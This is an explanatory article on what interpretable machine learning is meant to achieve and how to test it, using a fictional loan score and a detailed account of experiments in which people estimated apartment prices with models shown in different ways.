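# The goals of interpretable machine learning and how to test whether they are met

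## What is an interpretable model, and what do people want from one?

A predictive model is a rule that uses facts about a case to guess something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has flu, or what a flat will sell for. In machine learning, a computer program works out the rule from past cases, and the rule may contain three numbers or many millions. An interpretable model is one that its makers present so that a person can understand something useful about how it reaches its outputs. With a black-box model, people see the outputs but not the inner workings. The difference depends partly on presentation, since a lender can keep a simple formula secret and a researcher can attach an explanation to a complicated one.

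Doctors, judges, lenders, engineers and the people affected by decisions have all asked for interpretable models, but they mostly want different things from them.

### One loan score, four people

A hypothetical lender adds up risk points for each applicant and refuses a loan to anyone with 6 or more. Its model uses three inputs, usually called features. Each feature has a weight, which is the number of points that one unit of the feature adds or subtracts.

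| Feature | Weight | One applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | +3 each | 2 | 6 |
| Full tenths of monthly income that go on debt | +1 each | 4 | 4 |
| Years in current job, up to five | −1 each | 3 | −3 |
| Total | | | 7 |

This applicant gets no loan. The lender is fictional, but scores of this form are old and common. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines scoring systems as linear models whose users add, subtract and multiply a few small numbers, and traces them at least to criminal justice work in the 1920s. A scoring system with a table that converts the total into a probability is called a risk score. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) collects practitioners' reasons for liking them: medical staff can apply a score from memory without a computer, and a lender's scorecard is "so easy to explain and use". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*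 (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-rating company, chose logistic regression (a close relative of the sum above) for its credit models and named interpretability as a motive.

A program can also learn the points from data. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) illustrate their method on the records of 150,000 borrowers. The score predicts whether a borrower will have a payment at least 90 days overdue, using features chosen from a set of ten. They restrict the weights to small whole numbers, for instance from −5 to 5, and penalize each feature in the score to keep it short.

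Four people might each want something different from an explanation of the fictional lender's score. When an applicant asks whether clearing a credit card would help, the loan officer needs to work out what the model would then output. She also has to decide whether to accept the model's refusal, and she wants to notice errors, such as two late payments that were caused by a failure in the bank's own computers. The applicant wants to know why the lender said no, whether there is anything to dispute, and what to change before applying again. The developer worries that the score is wrong for whole groups of people, such as seasonal workers, who start a "new" job every spring. The regulator wants to know whether years in the job is a stand-in for something the law forbids a lender to use.

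Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The officer can do the sum correctly without knowing that the score fails for seasonal workers. The sum is correct for them too; the problem is how their job tenure relates to repayment, which the three weights do not show. Each question becomes testable once somebody names an outcome that an observer could record.

| Who typically asks | Question | Goal | Outcome an observer can record |
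|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | What will the model output for this applicant? | Prediction of the model (simulatability) | Gap between the officer's guess and the model's output |
| Loan officer | Should I go along with it? | Appropriate reliance | How often she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice |
| Loan officer | Is this one output wrong? | Error detection | How often she flags or corrects outputs that are in fact wrong |
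| Developer | Does a fault run through many cases? | Debugging | Whether he finds a known fault, and whether his repair works on new cases |
| Applicant | Can I dispute this, or change it? | Contesting or changing a decision | Whether she finds a valid ground for challenge, or a change that reverses the output |
| Regulator | Does the model treat a group unfairly? | Checking for unfairness | Whether the regulator can tell unfair models from fair ones |

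The table has no row for trust. Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and researchers usually measure it by asking the person. It differs from reliance, which is what the person does with the model's advice and which researchers measure by observing behaviour. An officer may report great trust in the score and still override it often. She may also over-rely on the model by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice, and a display that reduces one of these errors may increase the other.

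The people in the left-hand column come from research such as Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018). *Interpretable to Whom?* focuses on who can interpret a system rather than whether it is interpretable, and sorts the people around it into six roles: creators, who build it; operators, who feed it inputs; executors, who make the decisions; decision-subjects, who are affected by them; data-subjects, whose records trained it; and examiners, who audit it. In the paper's loan scenario, the staff who talk to customers are operators, while the senior employees who set the business rules are executors. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that people's goals can conflict. For example, a lender may fear that applicants who understand the score will game it. Lipton describes how a borrower can do this by requesting higher credit limits without spending more, which improves their debt ratio but doesn't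 make them more likely to repay.

Roles can mislead, though. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, drew on earlier literature to list seven objectives:

- debug or improve a model
- comply with standards or regulations
- decide how to act on an output
- justify an action to others
- understand how one's data is in use
- learn about a domain
- contest a decision

They warn against assigning each objective to one type of person. Activists with no training in machine learning may be the first to spot an error, and lawyers or judges may contest a decision about somebody else. This is a good reason to organise tests by goal and to use job titles as a hint about whom to recruit. Above the seven objectives they place two long-term goals, understanding and trust, which they call "difficult to define precisely" and do not expect anyone to accomplish directly.

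### Two ways to make a model interpretable

One approach is to build a model that people can read, such as the loan score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that not all linear models are interpretable, because people could not read a weighted sum with a thousand features even if they could see every weight.

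The other approach keeps the complex model and adds an explanation, which shows people why the model gave an output alongside the output itself. Several types of explanation are in use.

Feature attributions score how much each input contributed to one output. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to those outputs, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The reader sees a short list of these features. For a diagnosis of flu, it might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

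SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, gives each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to the model's output for a given input. This number is the average change in the output when the feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. The numbers add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output.

For a weighted sum with independent features SHAP has a shortcut: the attribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Say the lender's average applicant has 0.5 late payments, 3 tenths of income on debt and 4 years in the job, which makes an average score of 1.5 + 3 − 4 = 0.5. The applicant above then has these attributions:

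- late payments: 3 × (2 − 0.5) = +4.5
- debt: 1 × (4 − 3) = +1
- years in job: −1 × (3 − 4) = +1

The attributions add up to 6.5, the difference between 0.5 and 7. In the points table, three years of work lower the applicant's risk by 3 points, but in the attributions the same three years raise it by 1 point, because the average applicant has four years of work. Both displays are correct, but an applicant could draw opposite conclusions from them about whether her job history helped.

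Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that raised the model's score for a given class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute these maps from a late layer of an image-recognition network. They concede that a coarse map can show where the cat is without making clear why the network answered "tiger cat".

Similar examples are the past cases closest to the present one in the network's internal representation, such as earlier tumours that the network represents much like a new one. The reader can compare the new case with these precedents, much as doctors cite case studies, but has to work out without help which similarity mattered.

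A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have been given it with an income of £45,000.

There are several for the fictional applicant. Reducing debt payments to below 30% of income would bring the total to 5, and so would two more years in the job. One fewer late payment would bring it to 4, but the applicant can't undo a late payment. Wachter and colleagues recognize that the smallest change is not always the most useful, and suggest offering a varied set that takes into account what the person can change. They focus on the applicant's purposes, which are to understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time, and they argue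 that none of these requires an account of the model's internal logic.

A language model, the system behind a chatbot, can generate its own account of the reasons for its answer. This account is fluent but may not match the computation that produced the answer.

That last doubt applies to every added explanation. It concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A readable sum does not have this problem. As of 2026, researchers have not settled how faithful language models' explanations are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions that differed in one or two details. A second model had to predict the first model's answer to the altered question, with and without the first model's explanation of its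 original answer. The explanations cut the predictors' error rate by 11 to 37%, but about 5 to 15% of them, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were language models, so we don't know how much the same explanations would help a loan officer.

Studies disagree on whether bigger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a gain of 12 percentage points in faithfulness for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found a steady rise within one family of open models, Qwen 3, but no clear trend among commercial models. Some of this disagreement may arise because the first study checks whether the edits a model proposes flip its own prediction, while the second checks whether a model's explanation helps an outsider predict its behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026)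 is sceptical of the existing tests in general, partly because a model given the same input twice can produce a different answer and a different explanation the second time.

### Lipton's complaint

By 2016 researchers were calling many models interpretable but seldom saying what they meant. Lipton wrote that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and claims of interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that the term was ill-defined.

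His argument begins with a simple observation. The usual measures of a model's performance need its predictions and the right answers, and nothing else. If people ask for interpretability on top of that, they must care about something that those measures miss. In the literature he found five such things:

- trust
- causality, meaning clues about what causes what
- transferability, meaning good performance when conditions change
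- informativeness, meaning useful information for a human decision-maker
- fair and ethical decision-making

He points out that trust can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy test is enough and interpretability isn't needed. It might instead mean feeling at ease with the model or being willing to hand over control to it, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. His example for transferability is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who gets urgent care would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive, even though the model's predictions for them would have scored as accurate on past records.

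The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable are just as mixed. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers anything else one can extract from it afterwards. Attributions, heatmaps, similar examples and written reasons are all post-hoc. Transparency he splits by what it is that a person understands:

- The whole model (simulatability): a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time.
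- Its parts (decomposability): each input, weight and step has a plain meaning.
- The training procedure (algorithmic transparency): for example, a proof that training ends in a single solution.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of engineered inputs still has a well-understood training procedure but is no longer simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to take in as a whole. Decomposability is also fragile, because a weight can change with the model's other inputs. Lipton notes that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Likewise, the loan score's −1 for each year in the job might shrink or vanish if the lender added the applicant's age, so it would be a mistake to read it as "what a year in the job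 is worth".

He is also wary of post-hoc explanations tuned to satisfy an audience. He compares them to the reasons given for college admissions decisions, where talk of "leadership" has hidden racial or gender discrimination.

He makes the modest request that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. But his paper analyzes concepts and contains no experiments. It shows that the aims differ in meaning but leaves open whether they differ in practice, since a design that helps an officer predict the score might also help her catch its errors.

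### A property nobody can measure directly

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Designers can change *factors* such as the number of features, the complexity of the model, the visibility of its weights and the interface. Researchers can then measure *outcomes* in the people who use the model, such as how well they predict its output, how closely they follow it and whether they correct its mistakes. For example, a lender could cut ten features to three, show loan officers the weights or put a red border round unusual applications. It could then count how often officers correctly predict the model's output and how often they miss its errors. On this view, users' behaviour determines whether a model is interpretable, whatever the designer's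 intuition.

Psychologists use the term "latent" for traits such as anxiety, which they infer from a person's answers and symptoms. Such a trait is most useful when its signs rise and fall together. If the signs of interpretability moved in opposite directions, that would favor Lipton's view that the word covers several things over the view that it names a single latent property. Some signs did move in opposite directions in the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. People were best at predicting the output of a short model with visible weights, but seeing the weights could make them worse at correcting the model's big mistakes.

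Findings like that depend on three features of experimental design. The first is random assignment. Suppose the lender wants to know whether visible weights help officers catch errors. If officers choose their own screen, the careful ones may prefer the screen that shows the weights, and the lender will mistake the effect of their carefulness for an effect of the weights. If a coin toss decides each officer's screen, then with enough officers the two groups are alike on average in experience, patience and everything else, including things nobody recorded. A difference too large for chance to explain must then come from the screen.

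A comparison condition is the group that does without the change being tested, and the choice of group determines which question the experiment answers. Researchers can measure the effect of seeing a score's weights by comparing officers who see them with officers who use the same score but can't see them. To find out whether the model helps at all, they need a group of officers who have no score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included both kinds of comparison and kept the model's predictions identical across the displays, so only the presentation varied.

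In pre-registration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. An experiment with several displays and several outcomes allows many comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. The filed plan makes it hard for researchers to claim afterwards that they had expected those results. They may still explore the data later if they label the exploration as such, and readers can then treat the findings as hypotheses for the next experiment.

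## What happened when the same model was shown in different ways?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment sale prices, most of them with a model's help. They published the final version of their paper in 2021 at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers.

### One pricing rule, four displays

The apartments came from sales on the Upper West Side of New York City between 2013 and 2015. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to these sales, much like the loan score, and rounded the weights so that people could read them:

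price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A longer version of the model added six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers kept the three numbers above fixed and fitted only the six new weights. Each version accounted for 82% of the variation in sale prices. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers used only cases where the two versions agreed to the nearest $100,000, and participants saw only the rounded price, so they got the same advice from either version.

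Participants were randomly assigned to one of four displays, which showed either two features or eight, with the weights either visible or hidden. A separate baseline group worked without a model.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the people whose model used only two of them knew six facts that it didn't use. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts very well how often somebody goes to the movies. If you know the person has just broken a leg, you should ignore the model's prediction.

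Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each earned a flat $2.50. They read a description of their model and had to say correctly how many features it used before continuing. Then they practised on ten apartments. For each one they saw the model's predicted price, gave their own estimate and learned the actual sale price, so they could judge how good the model was.

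Participants then went through twelve new apartments and received no feedback. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw the model's actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price. Their guess about the model stayed on the screen during the last step, which turned out to matter.

### Three ways to score a guess

Call the model's price m, the participant's guess at that price u_m, and the participant's own estimate of the sale price u_a. The researchers defined two measures:

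- simulation error = |m − u_m|
- deviation = |m − u_a|

Suppose a participant expects the model to predict $1 million, but it predicts $1.2 million. After seeing that prediction, she estimates that the apartment sold for $1.1 million. Her simulation error is $200,000 and her deviation is $100,000. The researchers also recorded prediction error, |a − u_a|, where a is the actual sale price.

A small simulation error always means that a person can predict the model. Deviation is harder to interpret, because whether people should stay close to the model depends on how accurate it is. On the ten ordinary test apartments, the model prices shown to participants were off from the sale prices by $165,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for the estimates of people without a model. People who can't beat the model should stay close to it, so a small deviation is good on these apartments.

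The last two apartments were different. Apartment 12 had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the short model priced it like this:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With a single bathroom, the model's prediction for the apartment would have been $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, which a buyer probably wouldn't pay for them in such a small one-bedroom apartment. The long model's prediction also rounded to $1.5 million. A large deviation from the prediction is therefore good for this apartment if it is downward.

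Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented apartment 12 because their data had no apartment with an odd layout for which both versions made the same large mistake. Apartment 12 therefore has no true price, but their published apartment tables make their judgement plausible. The real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 925 square feet in the experiments sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million. The cheapest was apartment 11, which had two bathrooms. The short model priced it at $1.19 million, $541,000 too high.

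### Experiment 1: easier to predict, harder to correct

The researchers pre-registered three hypotheses. The first was that people would predict the model's output best when they saw two features with visible weights. The second was that, on ordinary apartments, people would follow that model more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. The third was that the displays would differ in how well people corrected the model's big mistakes, but the researchers didn't predict which display would do better. A person who understands a model may see where it goes wrong, but may also be more willing to go along with it. They write that their intuition favored visible weights.

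These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
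| No model | | | $331,000 |

The results supported the prediction about simulation. People who saw two weights had much lower simulation errors than the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the display made no difference. They still missed the model's prediction by $132,000 on average, although their screen showed everything they needed to calculate it exactly. People who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none.

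The prediction that people would follow a simple, visible model more closely failed. People's prices differed from the model's by $155,000 on average when they saw a two-feature model with its weights, and by $151,000 when they used an eight-feature model with its weights hidden (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). All four groups with a model did much better than the group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price.

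Showing people the model's weights did harm on apartment 12, which the model overpriced at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who could not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation when converted from the test result.

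For apartment 11, deviation did not differ detectably between the four displays (p = 0.379), but people who saw the weights made larger prediction errors (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). When an estimate lies between the true price and the model's price, a larger deviation reduces the prediction error by the same amount. The two measures can therefore give different results only if some people guessed above the model's price or below the true one. Prediction error is the better evidence here, because deviation is the same whether a person raises the model's inflated price or lowers it by a given amount. People without any model did best on this apartment, so the model made estimates worse, although it improved them for ordinary apartments.

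Participants also rated their confidence in the model's price on a five-point scale. Those shown the model with two visible weights were more confident in it than those shown the eight-feature model with its workings hidden, by 0.25 points (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001), but they did not follow its prices more closely. A researcher who measured only confidence might have concluded that people would rely more on the visible model. The comparison was unplanned, and the gap in confidence did not reappear in experiment 2 (p = 0.303).

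### Experiment 2: the same test at ordinary American prices

Apartments in experiment 1 cost $1.2 million on average, more than most Americans are used to paying, and participants may have relied on the model because they were unfamiliar with Manhattan prices. So experiment 2 divided the prices, maintenance fees and nearly all the weights by ten, and repeated the procedure with 750 new people. This time the researchers predicted the direction of the effect. They expected visible weights to make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, especially for the more unusual apartment.

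The results were much the same. Simulation error averaged $12,000 for the display with two visible weights and $20,000 to $26,000 for the other displays (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). Deviation was about $14,000 for both that display and the hidden eight-feature model (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626).

On apartment 12, people who saw weights again stayed closer to the inflated price, by about a third of a standard deviation (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). On apartment 11, the difference in how far people deviated fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.069), but prediction errors were again larger with visible weights (p = 0.008). The finding that had surprised the researchers therefore held in an independent sample, for which they had preregistered it as a hypothesis.

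### Experiment 3: estimate first, then see the model

Deviation has a blind spot. Suppose that the model says $1.2 million and two people both settle on $1.15 million. One had started at $1 million and moved most of the way towards the model, while the other had thought $1.15 million all along and ignored it. Both deviate by $50,000. To tell such people apart, experiment 3 used weight of advice, a measure from research on how people respond to other people's opinions. If u_1 is the person's estimate before seeing the model's price and u_2 the estimate afterwards, then:

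weight of advice = |u_2 − u_1| / |m − u_1|

The person who moved scores 150,000 / 200,000 = 0.75, and the person who ignored the model scores 0. Someone who adopts the model's price scores 1. The formula divides by zero when the initial estimate already equals the model's price, so the researchers left those cases out.

The measure works only if the display has not already influenced the initial estimate. In a small trial run, people made an initial estimate, saw the model and its price, and revised their estimate for each apartment in turn. Those who saw a model with two visible weights soon began to make initial estimates close to the model's prices before seeing them (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the rule of $350,000 a bathroom and $1,000 a square foot. Such learning is a possible benefit of a short visible model, since people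 may apply the rule to new cases, but it spoiled the measure. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected initial estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning any model.

The researchers recruited 1,000 new people, paid them $1.50 each and excluded one who reported technical problems. They returned the prices to Manhattan levels. A new group replaced the baseline group and saw the eight-feature display that hid the model's internals, with the word "Model" changed to "Human Expert".

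| Display | Weight of advice | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | 0.64 | $123,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | 0.64 | $125,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | 0.55 | $142,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | 0.60 | $131,000 |
| "Human Expert" | 0.61 | $127,000 |

The planned comparison between the model with two visible weights and the hidden eight-feature model again found no detectable difference in weight of advice (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205) or deviation (t(798) = −0.87, p = 0.384). The "Human Expert" label made no detectable difference either. Jennifer Logg had earlier found that people follow a computer more closely than a person when they know nothing about the quality of the advice. The researchers suspect that participants in this experiment had seen enough of the advice by the end to judge it on its merits.

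That one planned comparison found no difference in how closely people followed the model, but the appendix tables show differences in opposite directions between people who saw weights and people who did not. In experiment 1, people who saw weights, whether two or eight, strayed further from the model on ordinary apartments than people who did not (p = 0.016). In experiment 3, they stayed closer to it (p = 0.041) and gave its advice more weight (p = 0.001). The researchers had not filed hypotheses about these results and do not discuss them in the main text. The results may be flukes, or the effect of seeing weights may depend on whether people have just tried to predict the model or have just made an estimate of their own.

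In experiment 3, visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, on apartment 11 (p = 0.337) or apartment 12 (p = 0.847). This unexplained change led to the last experiment.

### Experiment 4: warning people about odd apartments

The researchers thought two things might have gone wrong in experiments 1 and 2. One was information overload, meaning that the numbers on the screen drew people's attention away from the apartment's odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency of a final estimate to move towards a number already in view, which in those experiments was the participant's own guess at the model's price. People with two visible weights guessed that price well, so on apartment 12 they had a figure near $1.5 million in front of them. People with hidden weights seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would mark down such a strange apartment, which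 left them with a lower and more sensible number on the screen.

This would also explain experiment 3, in which people looked at each apartment before they knew a model existed, and the number they could see was their own initial estimate.

Experiment 4 dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price, and with it that anchor. The 800 new participants each earned $1.00 and saw only the two-feature model. Half saw the model's weights and half did not. Within each group, half also saw a red message on the odd apartments, which said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. Participants saw five ordinary apartments, then the three-bathroom apartment from before, another ordinary one, and an even stranger one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The researchers now measured deviation with its sign, as u_a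 − m, so that only estimates below the model's price counted as corrections.

These were the average estimates:

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Visible weights, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden weights, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
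| Hidden weights, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, by about $110,000 on each apartment (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). The warning lowered estimates on both apartments (p < 0.001). Among people who received it, estimates did not differ significantly between those who saw the weights and those who didn't (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.101 for the smaller).

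After the warning, a $50,000 gap remained on the smaller apartment between participants who saw the model's weights and those who did not. The preregistered tests did not directly measure whether the warning shrank this gap for either apartment. A rough calculation from the published averages and t values suggests that it did for the larger apartment, where the gap went from $110,000 to nothing, but is inconclusive for the smaller one. Warned participants also still overpriced the larger apartment, putting it at $1.27 million, more than any real one-bedroom apartment in the experiments had sold for.

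### Was it really overload?

In experiment 4, visible weights did harm again even though no guess at the model's price was on the screen. The harm was a little over a third of a standard deviation, at least as large as before. Anchoring on that guess may have added to the harm in experiments 1 and 2, but the harm can occur without it. People may still have anchored on the model's price itself, which every group with a model could see.

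The main evidence for overload is that a warning drawing attention to the layout largely removed the harm. But the warning also told people what to do. If both groups obeyed it, their estimates would have converged whatever had caused the gap. Visible weights might instead make a price more persuasive. Seeing how $350,000 a bathroom leads to $1.5 million gives a person a reason to accept the figure, which seeing the figure alone does not. A warning that the apartment is unusual would also weaken that reason.

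If the amount of information on the screen caused the harm, eight visible weights should have hurt people's corrections more than two did. Neither of the first two experiments found clear evidence that the harm from visible weights depended on the number of features (p = 0.069 and p = 0.129 on apartment 12). In experiment 4, the supposedly overwhelming display added only two weights and a subtraction.

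The results for ordinary apartments fit information overload better. After seeing the results of experiment 4, the researchers went back to experiments 1 and 2 and found that people shown eight visible weights had larger simulation errors (p < 0.001 in both experiments), strayed further from the model (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012) and made larger prediction errors (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001) than people shown the other displays. The differences in prediction error were small, at most about $16,000 (1% of the average price) in experiment 1 and $4,000 (3%) in experiment 2.

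These comparisons are exploratory because the researchers chose them after looking at the graphs. In experiment 3, the same display did not produce unusually large deviations. Another possible explanation is that participants saw the long model's negative weight for total rooms as a mistake and trusted the model less. The weight was negative to make up for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms.

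Finding out what people attended to would require tracking their eyes or asking them to think aloud. The researchers did neither, and they list this as a limitation. Overload is a reasonable guess about why the harm occurred, but the harm is much better established than its cause, since it appeared in three separate samples.

### Does more information always hurt?

Later studies of other tasks suggest that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested material, such as facts about the training data and overall accuracy figures, that looks explanatory but reveals nothing about how the model works or whom it disadvantages. As people got more of this material, they agreed with the model more, and fewer noticed severe biases in its outputs.

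*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared different charts of biased models. Charts that explicitly showed how strongly each feature pushed the output, and in which direction, improved people's understanding of the model by 0.68 standard deviations and raised their perception of bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26.

In a bike-demand forecasting task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw a transparent model had lower average errors than people who saw a black box, whether or not they could adjust the model's forecasts. This is a descriptive trend, which is weaker evidence than a statistically significant difference.

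The apartment results suggest that relevant information can also do harm. The model's flaw was the figure of $350,000 a bathroom, and people who could see it did worse, perhaps because they had to notice the problem unprompted while doing another task. Someone asked to rate how biased a model is already knows what to look for, much like the participants who saw the red warning.

### What a designer could take from this

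Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the weights until somebody asks for them. They tested only the flag directly. The order of the steps changed between experiments 1 and 3, but so did several other things, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the early estimate contributed. No group could reveal hidden weights on request.

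The flag in experiment 4 was also more accurate than a real one would be. The researchers had made up the two odd apartments, so they could show the message on those two and no others. A working system would need a second model to spot unusual inputs, which the researchers propose. That model would miss some odd cases and flag some harmless ones, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

A model can also be badly wrong on an input that looks normal. One of the ten ordinary test apartments in experiment 1 had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet. The short model underpriced it by $560,000, a bigger error than the one on apartment 11. An alert for unusual layouts would not have flagged it. Similarly, if a lender puts a red border around strange applications, officers may catch more of the errors on those applications, but the border won't help them catch errors on ordinary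 ones.

### How far the results reach

All four experiments recruited lay people from one website and paid them a flat fee, so they had no financial stake in the accuracy of their estimates. A professional valuer with a client might look more closely at the bathrooms, or might know the market well enough to ignore the model. The tasks were also short, so the experiments can't show what happens after people have used a model for months.

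The evidence on mistakes comes from three apartments, two of them imaginary. The model overpriced all three because they had unusually many bathrooms. The study did not include an odd apartment that the model underpriced, or an error caused by another feature. Both versions of the model were weighted sums, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that other tasks and other kinds of model may give different results. They have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis or reuse the design.

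Experiment 1 found no difference between the displays in how closely people followed the model, but it could have missed a small one. The researchers planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation, so it could easily have missed a much smaller difference. The observed difference was about $4,000, and its t value implies that a true difference of more than about $20,000 in either direction would be hard to reconcile with the data. Since the apartments sold for $1.2 million on average, the data are compatible with a modest effect on how closely people follow the model, but not a large one.

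## Can people predict what the model will do?

People in the apartment experiments guessed what price the model would predict. This is forward simulation, in which a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In the other common test, counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts what the output would be if the input changed.

A loan officer does forward simulation when she predicts whether the next applicant's score will lead the lender to refuse the loan. She does counterfactual simulation when she predicts what would happen if the applicant with 7 points cut debt payments from 40% of income to 20%. The total would fall to 5, and the lender would approve the loan.

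### Scoring the predictions

Researchers measure what an explanation contributes by subtracting one accuracy from another:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose the officer correctly predicts the score's decision for 26 of 40 applicants (65%) without explanations and 30 of 40 (75%) with them, a gain of 10 percentage points. Some researchers prefer to report the share of errors that the explanations removed. The officer made 14 errors without explanations and 10 with them, so the explanations removed 4/14, or 29%, of her errors.

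The gain also depends on how well people do without help. If the lender refuses 36 of the 40 applicants, an officer who always guesses "refuse" scores 90%, so even a very good explanation can add little.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison for a language model that answers questions about a passage:

- without the explanation: guess₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: guess₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

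A predictor P, which may be a person or another program, guesses the model's answer to an altered input x′ twice. For the first guess, P sees x′, the original input x and the model's answer to it, y. For the second, P also sees the explanation e. Only e was added, so if the second guess is right more often, the explanation is the likely reason.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

The forward test measures almost nothing if the officer can see the feature attributions for the same applicant whose decision she has to predict. Suppose the attributions add up to 6.5 and the average score is 0.5. The total is 7, so she predicts "refuse". She can get every applicant right this way without learning anything that would help her predict the decision for a new applicant without the attributions.

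Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found this flaw in three earlier studies, which had used the same cases for the explanations and for the test. LIME's display, for example, includes an estimate of the model's output. They avoided the problem by separating learning from testing:

1. Participants study 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
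3. They return to the 16 study cases, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the same new cases again, without looking back at the study cases.

If the explanation is hidden during the test, it can help only if people learn something from it that applies to other cases. In the counterfactual test, people can still see the explanation, because it is about the original input and they are asked about an altered one.

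When a model is usually right, people can also score well by ignoring it and giving the correct answer. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases on which the model was wrong half the time, so a person who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, they balanced the altered inputs so that the output changed for half of them, and a person who always repeated the original output would also score 50%.

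The rule about hiding explanations makes less sense when the explanation is the model itself. An officer who reads the points table and adds up the points is using the skill being tested, which is running the model. Studies of small, readable models therefore leave the model in view.

### Running a small model by hand

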